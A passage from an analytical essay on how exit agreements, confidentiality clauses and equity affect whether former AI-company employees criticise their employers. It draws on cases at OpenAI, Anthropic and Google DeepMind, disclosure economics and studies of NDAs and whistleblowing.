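Vendrov also recalls a co-founder who complained after the office served free sushi and said he would rather have rice and beans. Even in a well-paid industry, an employee could perhaps forget about his shares in a place like that, especially when few people had heard of the company. Vendrov admits that he reconstructed much of the essay from memory, and people may remember their motives as purer than they were. But he could easily have claimed credit for a sacrifice and chose not to.

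He may have ended up losing more than Coxon, because early employees had the cheapest options. He could not have known in 2023 how far the shares would rise, so their eventual value is a poor measure of how much he was willing to give up.

His resignation did not give him any more freedom to speak. He published his criticisms years later, in an essay where he also praised brilliant colleagues and leaders who could be receptive to criticism, and warned readers not to generalize from his experience to all of Anthropic. He could presumably have written the same essay if he had stayed until his first shares vested.

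### Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch

Two researchers who left Google DeepMind in October 2026 took a legal risk by criticising Google, because their contracts forbade them to do so for the rest of their lives.

Liguori, a research engineer in London, had worked at Google for three years, according to Glavcom's Ukrainian news report *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ*. On 21 October she told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She acknowledged in the interview that she was "in principle" not allowed to criticise the company, but she thought the public interest justified breaking the ban.

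Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had quit earlier that month, also over military work. He says that he first tried to change the clause from inside the company, through a formal protected disclosure in September, and that nothing changed. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that he posted the clause on X on the day of Liguori's interview and complained that it "forbids any criticism forever". The clause came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024, so he may have risked being accused of breaching confidentiality as well as of disparagement.

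Neither account mentions any lost equity. Both researchers presumably gave up unvested shares when they resigned, as most people in the industry do. Google had less power over the shares they had already earned, because its parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded and former employees can sell their shares without the company's invitation.

Employees who spoke out risked being sued for damages, and they could not easily judge how likely that was. It was unclear whether every criticism of a military contract would count as a protected disclosure under British law, but Google might have decided that suing a researcher over her moral objections would look terrible. Liguori said that people at the company were also "scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk".

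On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Liguori and Kirsch had spoken nine days earlier, without that assurance. The promise removed most of the risk, and neither appears to have paid damages.

Liguori used her freedom to criticise things that were already largely public. Besides the BBC interview, she talked to The Intercept about a classified AI deal with the Pentagon, which had been announced in April, and about Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Kirsch doubted that Google could control how the military used its technology in classified systems.

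Liguori's interview also led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause.

### Speaking at a lower price

Other employees have spoken without giving up so much. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Kokotajlo helped to organise in June 2024. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. By staying anonymous, the six avoided most of the risk, but readers could not judge their record or ask them what they had seen.

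Neel Nanda signed under his own name while working at Google DeepMind. He said he had no particular complaint about his employer and wanted all AI companies to protect people who raised concerns. This was easier for a current employee to say than that his company was reckless. He still works at Google DeepMind and leads a research team.

How much employees risked by speaking also depended heavily on when they left. Carroll Wainwright left OpenAI in June 2024, after it had withdrawn its old exit terms, and said publicly that his faith in its non-profit structure had "significantly waned", according to AIWI. Two months earlier, Kokotajlo had expected to give up $1.7 million to be free to speak. Mills notes that most researchers who resigned from Google over safety did so after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested. They may have been as worried as Coxon, but they had less to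 lose by leaving.

### What each person gave up, and why

The two kinds of financial loss differ in whether the person could have kept the money by leaving quietly. Kokotajlo could have signed and secured his equity, and Aschenbrenner could have signed and received nearly $1 million. Coxon and Vendrov would have lost their unvested shares even if they had stayed quiet, because they resigned.

Coxon's case is a little less clear. He could hardly have published his posts in September and kept his job until November, so he lost the shares due in November partly because he spoke when he did. He lost the rest of his grant because he left Anthropic. Vendrov did not speak publicly at the time, so his whole loss came from leaving.

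Kokotajlo became famous for giving up his equity, though he probably did not have to give it up in the end. Of the six, only Aschenbrenner seems to have permanently lost money because he refused to promise silence, and the evidence for that is his own account.

| Person | What was at stake | How certain the loss looked | Outcome | What the choice allowed | Source of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
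| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Vested equity worth $1.7–2 million | Close to certain in his eyes, though open to challenge in court | Very probably kept | Criticism of OpenAI, but no release from confidentiality | Refusing to promise silence |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Nearly $1 million of unvested equity, offered in return for signing | Certain, unless he challenged his dismissal | Lost, by his account | Criticism of OpenAI and possible legal claims over his dismissal | Refusing to sign a release that included silence |
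| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Unvested equity, value unpublished | Certain | Lost | Speaking two months sooner, with no stake in Anthropic | Mostly leaving, partly speaking early |
| Ivan Vendrov, Anthropic, 2023 | Unvested equity, value unpublished | Certain, but he did not think about it | Lost | No additional freedom to speak | Leaving |
| Sofia Liguori, Google DeepMind, 2026 | A lawsuit and damages | Uncertain | Google said it would not enforce the clause | Criticism of Google's military work | Breaking a contractual ban |
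| Andreas Kirsch, Google DeepMind, 2026 | A lawsuit and damages | Uncertain | Google said it would not enforce the clause | The same criticism, and publication of the clause itself | Breaking a contractual ban |

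## The view that such costs silence accurate critics

On one view, the public lost a lot of true information when OpenAI's former employees signed the lifelong non-disparagement promise, because the threat of losing vested equity deters accurate and inaccurate criticism equally. Suppose two researchers leave a company with $1 million each in vested equity. One has correctly worked out from public documents that the company broke a safety promise, and the other has misread the same documents. If they publish, both lose the full $1 million, even though the first is right.

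The main effect of a non-disparagement clause may be to restrict true statements. In most countries, a company can already sue for defamation over false statements of fact that damage it. The clause extends its power to true statements and opinions. It also helps the company against some falsehoods, because defamation suits are hard to win, but a company that only wanted to stop falsehoods would have much less use for it.

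The threat of losing equity also tends to be strongest for the employees who know the most. Equity builds up with years of service, so an engineer who stayed for five years has usually seen more decisions, and has more to lose, than one who left after six months. If the longer-serving engineer keeps quiet and the other talks, public criticism becomes less accurate as well as rarer.

Outsiders could allow for all this if they knew about the agreement, but departing OpenAI employees had promised to keep it secret. Before May 2024, an outsider who noticed how few former employees criticised the company could reasonably have taken that as a good sign.

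### What an outsider can read into silence

In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately worked out when silence should count as bad news. Suppose used cars of a certain model are worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000, in equal numbers, and every seller has an inspection report proving which. If buyers offer the average of $3,000 for a car without a report, owners of $4,000 and $5,000 cars do better by showing theirs. Buyers realise this and offer only $2,000 for the rest, so owners of $3,000 cars show their reports too. The offer then falls to $1,500, and owners of $2,000 cars show theirs. Buyers can safely assume that a seller who still shows nothing has a $1,000 car.

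This works only if buyers know that every seller has a report. In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed that when buyers don't know this, some sellers gain by withholding bad reports. Suppose half the sellers never had an inspection, for reasons unrelated to the car, and buyers cannot tell which half. A car without a report might be an average one whose owner has nothing to show, so buyers will pay about $2,570 for it. Owners who have reports on $1,000 and $2,000 cars withhold them and get more than their cars are worth.

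The seller in this example is speaking about her own car, whereas a former AI company employee is more like a mechanic who has worked on it. The example therefore doesn't show that silent employees must be hiding bad news. Mechanics who are free to talk mostly mention faults, so a mechanic's silence is a fairly good sign. It is a weaker sign if the seller may have paid the mechanic to keep quiet and the buyer cannot find out. Owners of bad cars benefit from that doubt, as they do in Dye's version, although here the mechanic is silent rather than the owner.

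Grossman and Milgrom's argument fits the company's own silence better. A company whose former employees are free to criticise it can easily prove this by publishing its exit papers. Once people know to ask for the papers, a company that refuses to share them probably has restrictive terms in them. Few outsiders knew to ask before May 2024, so OpenAI lost little by keeping its papers private.

Owners of good cars also have more to gain by speaking than contented former employees do. The owners readily show their reports because they get a better price, whereas a contented former employee gains almost nothing by announcing that she is content and free to say otherwise, so she rarely does.

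### Ten silent witnesses

A calculation helps show how much outsiders lose. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has neglected a serious risk. If it has, there is a 50% chance that a former employee who knows the facts would say so publicly. If it hasn't, there is still a 25% chance that she would make the same accusation, through error or resentment.

She says nothing. The likelihood ratio of her silence is 0.5 divided by 0.75, or two thirds, so the outsider should move from even odds to odds of 2 to 3, a 40% chance. If ten such witnesses all stay silent, he multiplies the odds by two thirds ten times and the chance falls to about 2%, which nearly clears the company.

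Now suppose speaking is expensive, and the cost cuts the two probabilities to 10% and 5%. The ratio for one silence is 0.90 divided by 0.95, which is so close to 1 that his belief falls only to 49%. Ten silences lower it to 37%.

| | Speaking is free | Speaking is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a witness speaks if the charge is true | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that she speaks if it is false | 25% | 5% |
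| Outsider's belief after one silence | 40% | 49% |
| Outsider's belief after ten silences | 2% | 37% |
| Chance that at least one of ten speaks if the charge is true | 99.9% | 65% |
| Belief after the most likely response to a true charge | 81% (five of ten speak) | 55% (one of ten speaks) |

One critic and nine silent colleagues leave the outsider only 55% confident that the charge is true, hardly better informed than when he started. So a 65% chance of getting one critic at the higher cost is not enough. When employees can speak without penalty, a true charge typically brings out five critics and raises his confidence to 81%.

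The worst case is an outsider who doesn't know about the cost. He assumes that all ten silent people were free to talk and puts the chance that the charge is true at 2%, when he should have said 37%. If he suspects even a 10% chance that a secret contract has made speaking costly for all ten, their silence should lower his belief only to about 24%. Ten free people would all keep quiet about a true charge only once in a thousand times, so complete silence also makes a secret contract more likely. But his suspicion harms honest companies, because a company that never asked anyone for such a promise can no longer point to its former employees' silence as evidence in its favour.

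All these figures assume that the witnesses decide independently, meaning that once we know whether the charge is true, one person's silence doesn't make another's more likely. Former colleagues hardly ever meet that condition, because they have signed the same papers, ask each other for advice, and may have learned what they know from the same meeting. If nine of them copy the tenth, their ten silences provide no more evidence than one, and the outsider should put the probability that the charge is true at 40% instead of 2%, even when speaking carries no penalty.

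The example also assumes that the cost deters four out of five would-be speakers whether they are right or wrong. If it deterred mistaken critics more than accurate ones, each remaining statement would be more likely to be accurate. Research on AI companies has not tested this assumption, but research on other industries gives some idea of how strongly contracts and money affect who speaks.

### When three states loosened the contracts

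It is hard to learn much by comparing employers that use secrecy agreements with those that don't. American industries where more workers have signed these agreements get higher ratings on Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers anonymously. The agreements may be suppressing complaints, or those industries may be better places to work.

Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, avoided this problem by studying three states that changed their laws. California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, stopped employers from using contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work. California's law covered all unlawful acts in the workplace, explicitly named non-disparagement agreements and applied to existing contracts. New Jersey's covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment.

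The study used more than three million Glassdoor reviews from 2015 to 2021. Within each of the three states, the researchers first compared how ratings changed in industries where secrecy agreements are common, such as finance (70% of workers), and in industries where they are rarer, such as construction (41%). This removes the effect of other laws the states passed around the same time, such as rules on harassment training, as long as those laws affected all industries equally. The researchers then subtracted the same difference in states that had not changed their laws, to remove national trends in particular industries.

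Workers became more critical. Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that, in the final version of the study, the average rating fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more under "cons" and no more under "pros". In the 2022 version, they were also about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, as one would expect if they feared retaliation less.

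Some evidence suggests that the laws released accurate criticism, not just more of it. Ratings fell mainly at companies that already had low ones. If the contracts had only been holding back habitual complainers, one would expect a more even fall, since most workplaces have a few. The new reviews therefore at least agreed with what other workers had said about the same companies, although nobody checked individual complaints. Sockin and colleagues also found that workers filed more complaints with the federal agencies for discrimination and workplace safety, which is a more serious step than posting a bad review. *Building Human Capital*, a paper on workplace transparency, cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that limits on NDAs led to substantially more safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers.

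News coverage of NDAs peaked around the time the states passed the laws, and the researchers attribute 20–30% of the changes in ratings and concealment to that coverage. Many workers may never have heard of the laws themselves.

The direction of the result probably applies to AI companies better than its size does. The laws freed people to talk about unlawful conduct, whereas an AI researcher may want to warn about something legal. Anonymity also gave Glassdoor reviewers some protection, though employers have brought over 100 lawsuits to find out who wrote reviews. A researcher who gives an interview under her own name lacks that protection, and unlike the average reviewer, she may have a million dollars in equity. Both differences suggest that the contracts had a stronger effect at OpenAI than in the average American workplace. But a well-known AI researcher can find a journalist and a free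 lawyer much more easily than a construction worker can.

### Equity, rewards and corporate fraud

Shares can discourage employees from speaking even if no contract makes the shares conditional on silence. Companies that falsify their accounts usually do so to push up their share price, so employees with stock options gain while the fraud lasts and lose when somebody reveals it. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether companies take advantage of this. Fortune (2017) described their sample as 663 companies that faced litigation over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011.

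While they were misreporting, these companies granted ordinary employees options worth an average of 2.49% of all their shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. Among the misreporting companies, those that faced no whistleblowing allegations had granted 2.44%, compared with 1.37% at those that faced at least one. Call and colleagues conclude that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a reason to stay quiet.

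In his discussion of the paper, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and wanted further research to rule out other explanations. Growth could explain both the options and the misreporting, because a fast-growing company grants many options and is also under more pressure to keep its share price up. Employees who are getting rich may also trust their managers more and look less closely at the accounts, in which case they would have had nothing to report.

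One can even argue that equity encourages employees to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that people with a long-term stake in a company should want fraud stopped before it gets out of control. An employee who thinks her AI company is heading for a disaster might reason the same way, though she would probably tell her managers before she told a newspaper.

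Ordinary share ownership probably gives employees of an AI company less reason to hide a safety problem than it gives employees of a company with false accounts to hide the fraud. News of fraud reliably lowers the share price, but safety warnings may not. Anthropic listed at more than three times its April price two months after Jacob Coxon's resignation posts had drawn over 115 million views. But a private company can threaten one employee's shares without affecting anyone else's, which gives that employee a much stronger reason to keep quiet than a small fall in the price would.

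Colleagues may also pressure one another. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which people behaved dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward, and suggest that a rise in an AI company's market value could have this effect on its staff. They also mention employees who keep quiet because they do not expect anything to change.

If fear of losing money keeps people quiet, a financial reward should encourage them to speak up. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found evidence of this in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* They collected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and read around 800 news items on each case to identify who first exposed it. Of the cases not revealed by the companies themselves, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group and well ahead of auditors or the financial regulator.

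That is a small share for the people with the best view of events, and the study shows why most of them might have hesitated. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. More than a third of all employee whistleblowers hid their identity. Many of those quoted said they would not blow the whistle again.

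Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care companies do a lot of business with the government, and American law gives people who expose fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money it recovers. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million.

The rewards do not seem to have attracted many bad claims. The share of frivolous lawsuits, which the study defined as those that courts dismissed or companies settled for under $3 million, was lower in health care than elsewhere. This supports the view that costs silence accurate critics. Employees in other industries presumably notice fraud about as often, so many of them must have known about fraud and decided that it was not worth reporting.

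The comparison rests on only 27 employee whistleblowers, and health care differs from other industries in many ways. Dyck and colleagues checked two of these differences, heavier regulation and flatter management, and the gap remained. They also note that they could study only people who spoke. People who stayed silent because they judged the consequences too severe do not appear in the data, so the consequences of speaking are probably worse than the whistleblowers' experience suggests.

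The study also tested whether employees behaved more like investors with a stake to protect at companies in the top quarter for average option holdings, which meant above $6,699. Being in that group made no difference to the results. But unvested option gains at Anthropic in September 2026 averaged nearly $9 million per employee, more than a thousand times that threshold. These data can't show how people behave when they have that much to lose.

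Accounting fraud is also easier to act on than a safety concern. It is illegal, investigators can check it against the books, and the government may recover money to share with the person who reported it. A researcher who believes a model is too dangerous to release often has none of these advantages. She faces similar costs with a smaller chance of being proved right, so the share of accurate critics who keep quiet could be higher in AI than in finance.

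### Using those who can speak to find those who cannot

Outsiders might still learn something from silence if they could find out who was free to talk. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* asked released employees to announce that they were free, but most of them had little to gain by doing so. Jacob Hilton, the former OpenAI researcher, gave several reasons why released people might say nothing. Some still feared retaliation, some were taking their time, and many did not want to attach their names to a controversy or had no wish to criticise OpenAI anyway.

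The proposal also has a legal weakness that the warrant canaries behind it do not share. Warrant canaries work because the American government has much less power to make a company lie than to make it keep a secret. One reader pointed out that a private contract may be able to require speech, so a company could write future agreements to counter the canary. The reader still thought the idea would work for OpenAI's existing agreements, finding it hard to imagine the company suing somebody for failing to lie.

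The post listed people in policy and safety testing, including senior figures at the American and British AI safety institutes, the American standards agency NIST and Apollo Research, which tests AI models. The authors could not see how people could regulate or evaluate OpenAI properly if they were legally barred from criticising it.

These people did have something to gain from an announcement, because their jobs depend on public trust. Of the nine leaders whom the post originally named, four turned out to be free and said so. If free people in such jobs respond at that rate, they stay silent five times in nine, and the likelihood ratio of a silence is 1.8. An outsider who had put the chance that a particular official was still under the agreement at 20% should have raised it to about 31%. Silence is much stronger evidence here than it is for ordinary former employees, but it is nowhere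 near enough to accuse anyone.

Hilton doubted that the agreement mattered much to people in these roles. He argued that they already have a good reason not to attack individual companies in public, because they want to look impartial, and that several of the jobs require them to give up their shares. He added that he had a financial interest in OpenAI and had been under one of the agreements until recently.

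Other readers answered that public attacks were not the main concern. An evaluator might hesitate to publish a test in which OpenAI did worse than its competitors, in case the company treated it as disparagement. Even if she ignored the agreement, outsiders would have only her word for it. They would also judge her work differently if they knew that, as well as owning shares in OpenAI, she had promised not to criticise it, but the secrecy clause prevented her from telling them about the promise. Hilton accepted part of this and agreed that the damage is greater the more prominent and credible the signer is.

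The two sides also disagreed about the burden of proof. One participant wanted clear evidence that the agreement had affected somebody's decisions before calling it a breach of trust. Another asked how anyone could find such evidence, since a person holding back criticism looks just like a person who has none. A third described a hypothetical case that might provide it, in which an official in a position of trust has to give a judgement on OpenAI and says something bland. It later emerges that she knew of a problem she could have mentioned under ordinary confidentiality but not under the non-disparagement clause.

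That test is fair for accusing an individual but too strict for deciding whether to appoint her. A court that learns a judge owes money to one of the parties replaces the judge without waiting for proof that the debt has changed a verdict.

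## The view that other pressures explain most of the silence

Some people who signed OpenAI's exit agreement think other pressures did more to keep them quiet. Beth Barnes, who signed it and now leads research at METR, wrote in 2024 that, as far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty for criticising OpenAI had never affected her decisions. She agreed that many researchers at AI companies, herself included, had felt unable to share honest criticism with more than a few people they trusted. But she thought the biggest reasons were confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over their critics, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts instead of campaigners.

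Barnes thinks AI companies should have no non-disparagement clauses, so she was not defending OpenAI. But she does have an interest in the answer, because people would trust METR's tests less if they suspected that a contract had influenced the results.

She was also unusually hard to threaten with money. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity, and in 2023 she sold all of it to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. She was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take the equity back or stop her from selling it. We can therefore infer little from her experience about somebody like Daniel Kokotajlo, who knew about the threat and had most of his family's wealth at stake.

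Jacob Hilton, who still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he joined the same online discussion, thought that enforcing the clause would have made the company look extremely bad. He therefore believed its effect depended on how restricted each signer felt. He wrote that some may have felt very restricted, while others may not even have noticed the clause when they signed.

### Keeping a promise that no court would enforce

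Barnes thought signing probably had some effect on her. She wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. METR sometimes tests models weeks before their release, which it can do only if the companies give it access.

A clause can therefore deter someone who would win in court. One commenter in *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, a forum discussion, thought the agreement was completely unenforceable, with two caveats, and Barnes later received legal advice that it was probably unenforceable. But if she had relied on that advice and published a harsh attack on OpenAI, the next company considering whether to show her an unreleased model would have known that she broke a promise once a lawyer told her it was safe. People who never consult a lawyer may not even know that they could win. The former employee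 who left OpenAI in its non-profit days had no equity to lose, yet he asked the company's permission before mentioning his agreement.

Barnes's account is thus better evidence that money mattered little to her than that the clause did.

### Power that needs no contract

The informal penalties Barnes had in mind included firing a critic's former colleagues and lying to other staff about the critic's conduct. Outsiders rarely see such penalties, but they have occasionally seen a company act against someone who had no exit agreement. Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast about AI, was an outside tester of GPT-4 before its release. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, he recalls finding the testing project too small and the early safety measures ineffective. He took his concerns to OpenAI's board, and by his account the company dismissed him from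 the project for it. He had no equity and did not depend on the income, which he thinks made his position easier than an employee's.

His guest, AIWI founder Karl Koch, said that organisations that test OpenAI's models are in a tough position because OpenAI can refuse them access in future. This makes two of Barnes's explanations hard to separate. An evaluator may avoid criticising a company because she wants to be impartial or because she needs access to its next model, and she may not be sure which.

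AIWI has faced pressure too. When it asked AI companies in 2025 to publish their whistleblowing policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which does not name the company.

### Why confidentiality hides more of the evidence

A former employee who wants to show that her company rushed its safety tests needs dates, messages and results. Her confidentiality clause covers all of them, so the non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public facts, as Barnes pointed out.

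If a non-disparagement clause stops an employee from making an argument based on public facts, a journalist or rival researcher can still make much the same argument, though with less authority. But nobody outside the company can supply the internal messages and test results that a confidentiality clause covers. So the public probably loses more evidence to confidentiality clauses than to non-disparagement clauses, even though confidentiality clauses look more reasonable and companies have good reasons for them.

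Employees may also be unsure where confidentiality ends. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff might fear breaching their contracts by talking to outside reviewers, even when the company has agreed to the review. They suggest that managers explain exactly what the agreements cover and what staff should share. In July 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require them to ask permission before taking concerns to a regulator, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such reports. Even if that is true, an employee who read the agreement as the insiders did would have believed they needed the company's permission to report it.

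Barnes wanted companies to protect employees who raise safety concerns, even if they disclose confidential information in doing so. She also liked a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano, under which a company would mark some of its public statements as open to correction. Employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions, and the company would have to display them beside the statement. If a company promised to pause development at a certain level of capability until it had certain safeguards, an employee could write "this is not what we are preparing to do" without leaking a document. Readers could not check the remark, but they would know that somebody inside disputed the promise.

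### The 2024 release as a test

In May 2024, OpenAI released most of its former employees from their non-disparagement clauses but left their confidentiality clauses in place. The change offers a rough test of these explanations. If the non-disparagement clauses had been the main restraint, one would expect former employees who had been silent to come forward with specific new criticism.

Twelve days later, Kokotajlo and twelve others published the open letter on the right to warn. The journalist Casey Newton was disappointed, writing in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the only specific complaint Kokotajlo made in the accompanying New York Times article was the rumour about Microsoft's tests of Bing. He also complained that people who sign such letters have little to say about what safe development would look like in practice.

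Newton acknowledged that the letter offered a possible explanation, since its signatories said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. That is a good answer to his first complaint, because the rumour about Bing was specific only because it came from inside the company, but a poor answer to the second, because nobody needs secret information to describe good safety practice. On the day the letter appeared, Leopold Aschenbrenner published 165 pages on the path to superintelligence and its dangers. Newton preferred these to the letter, although he thought their hypotheses were still untestable.

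The letter is a weak test of the release's effect, because Kokotajlo had never signed the exit agreement, Carroll Wainwright left after OpenAI had withdrawn it, and four of the six anonymous signatories from OpenAI still worked there. Hilton is a better example, because OpenAI had released him only days before the letter.

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They were Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reports that their brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them.

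This is better evidence that the clause mattered. The old agreement would have forbidden much of what the twelve wrote, and they could argue about OpenAI's restructuring largely from public facts. But the release could have freed at most nine of them, because Krueger and Kokotajlo were never under the clause and Wainwright left too late to be bound by it.

Markov added a personal declaration in which he accused Sam Altman of lying about the exit agreements. He also called OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to put safety and the benefit of humanity first, a "smoke screen" for recruiting idealistic staff. He told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was still in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Equity didn't silence him, but it may have silenced others, who would not appear in a court filing.

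Two watchdog groups published a collection of criticism of OpenAI in June 2025. Nolan (2025) points out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of it had already appeared in the press. Jan Leike's complaint that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products" was older still. He posted it on X as he left, before former employees were released from their non-disparagement agreements. A collection of this kind naturally contains old material, but one might have expected more new criticism after hundreds of former employees had been free to speak for a year.

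More specific information has come from people who withheld their names. AIWI identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists, including six about OpenAI and five about xAI. In April 2025, for example, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. A former employee who said this under her own name would risk a claim for breach of confidentiality, even if she had not signed a non-disparagement agreement.

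This fits Barnes's explanation well, but anonymity protects a source against every kind of penalty, so it does not show which one the source feared. Some of the sources may also have been current employees, who were not bound by any exit agreement. Anonymity is also incomplete protection. In one of the sixteen cases, OpenAI's security team had connected a version of ChatGPT to internal messages and documents to work out which employees had access to leaked information. AIWI relied on published accounts and did not ask the companies to confirm them.

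### Two locks on the same door

Somebody under two restrictions may stay silent when a company lifts only one, so the small amount of specific new criticism by named people does not prove that the non-disparagement clause hardly mattered.

In a hypothetical group of 100 former employees, each has a sound criticism. Ten could make their case from public facts, and the other 90 would need confidential ones. Everyone respects the confidentiality clause, and four out of five also respect the non-disparagement clause.

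| What the company lifts | Number who speak | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | |
| Non-disparagement clause only | 10 | 8 |
| Confidentiality clause only | 20 | 18 |
| Both | 100 | 98 |

When the company lifts the non-disparagement clause, the number of critics grows fivefold, but 90 people are still silent, so an observer might think little has changed. Confidentiality is the stronger restraint in this example, yet lifting it alone would free only 18 people to speak. Most of the silence depends on both clauses together, so there is no good way to attribute the larger share to either one.

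OpenAI's release of people from the non-disparagement clause was an imperfect test of how much the clause mattered. Former employees who kept their equity still needed the company's invitation to sell it, and some doubted that the release was legally binding. These concerns would have made the clause look less important than it was, because people still had reason to stay silent after the release. The scandal would have made it look more important, because journalists were suddenly eager to hear from anyone who had worked at OpenAI, and some people might have spoken then even without the release. The record since 2024 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the clause alone was holding back many detailed revelations, but it is compatible with the clause having silenced some people whose criticism rested on public facts.

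### What employees say about speaking up

Employees had concerns well before the release. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a March 2024 report, commissioned by the American government, which claimed that workers at leading AI companies were seriously worried about the safety of their work. Their public silence at the time can't simply have meant they were content.

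AIWI has since surveyed insiders anonymously about what makes it hard to raise concerns. It sent separate survey links for each company through its own network and later added a public call. Koch described the first results in his interview with Labenz. About half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something was a serious risk. None was confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it, and over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Koch also said that 55% of respondents had never heard of the internal whistleblowing policy their company claims to have.

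These percentages are rough. People who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, and Koch estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to notice the most serious problems, so any survey of them will be small. An employee who stays silent because she doubts her own judgement, rather than because she is afraid, may be right to wait, and a better contract would not make her any surer.

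The individual answers come closer to what Barnes described. *AI Companies*, AIWI's appeal for companies to publish their policies, quotes one respondent who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using the official channels. Another found it uncomfortable even to ask how the procedures worked. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. Under such a system, employees could reveal themselves as possible critics just by learning their rights.

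Some employees who are silent in public may be raising concerns inside their companies. *Call on AI companies*, a 2025 post for the same campaign, notes that researchers and engineers routinely discuss problems with colleagues, especially problems that are less clear-cut than fraud. It cites the American financial regulator's finding that three-quarters of the whistleblowers it rewarded had first tried to solve the matter internally. Outsiders would not hear about concerns that a company had dealt with well, or usually about those it had brushed aside.

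Workers outside the leading AI companies describe similar obstacles. Researchers interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations for the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026). The engineers could identify problems such as unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to address them. Few of these engineers can have had millions of dollars in equity at stake, so employers can evidently discourage staff without that kind of leverage.

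Nearly all this evidence concerns people who still have the job. It shows that much of the silence begins long before anyone sees an exit agreement, but it is less useful for explaining why the silence continues after they leave. Working with Coventry University, AIWI has designed a further survey with direct questions about barriers to speaking up, and it plans to publish a report. The survey is open to employees of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it seems to leave out former employees, the only people who could say whether the clause kept them quiet.

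## The view that paying a price makes a claim more credible

Many people believe a critic more readily if speaking cost her money. A former employee who loses nothing by attacking an AI company may be settling a score, enjoying the attention or helping her new employer. These explanations look less likely if she gave up $1 million that she could have kept by staying silent, as most of her colleagues did, because few people would pay that much for revenge or publicity.

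News outlets made this argument about Jacob Coxon as soon as he told Axios that he had left Anthropic before his shares vested. NDTV wrote that people who raise alarms about an employer usually wait until their money is safe, but that Coxon had not. It concluded that whenever someone gives up real money to voice a fear, "it becomes a little harder for everyone else to brush it off". Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* treated the lost shares as a measure of how serious his concerns were, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* mentioned the equity in its headline.

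Some coverage sharpened the contrast with earlier critics from Google. Mills had only presumed that their stock had vested, but NDTV wrote that most of them had "cashed out their stock first". People can leave a company with vested shares without selling any.

Coxon himself argued only that he no longer gained from a higher Anthropic valuation. This removed one reason to mislead people, but the same would be true of a researcher whom Anthropic had never offered shares and who had given up nothing. The press also wanted to conclude, from the money Coxon lost, that he must have meant what he said.

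### Why listeners discount free talk

Economists call a claim that costs nothing to make "cheap talk". In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when a speaker knows more than the listener but wants a slightly different outcome, cheap talk can convey only vague information. It can convey more when their interests are closer.

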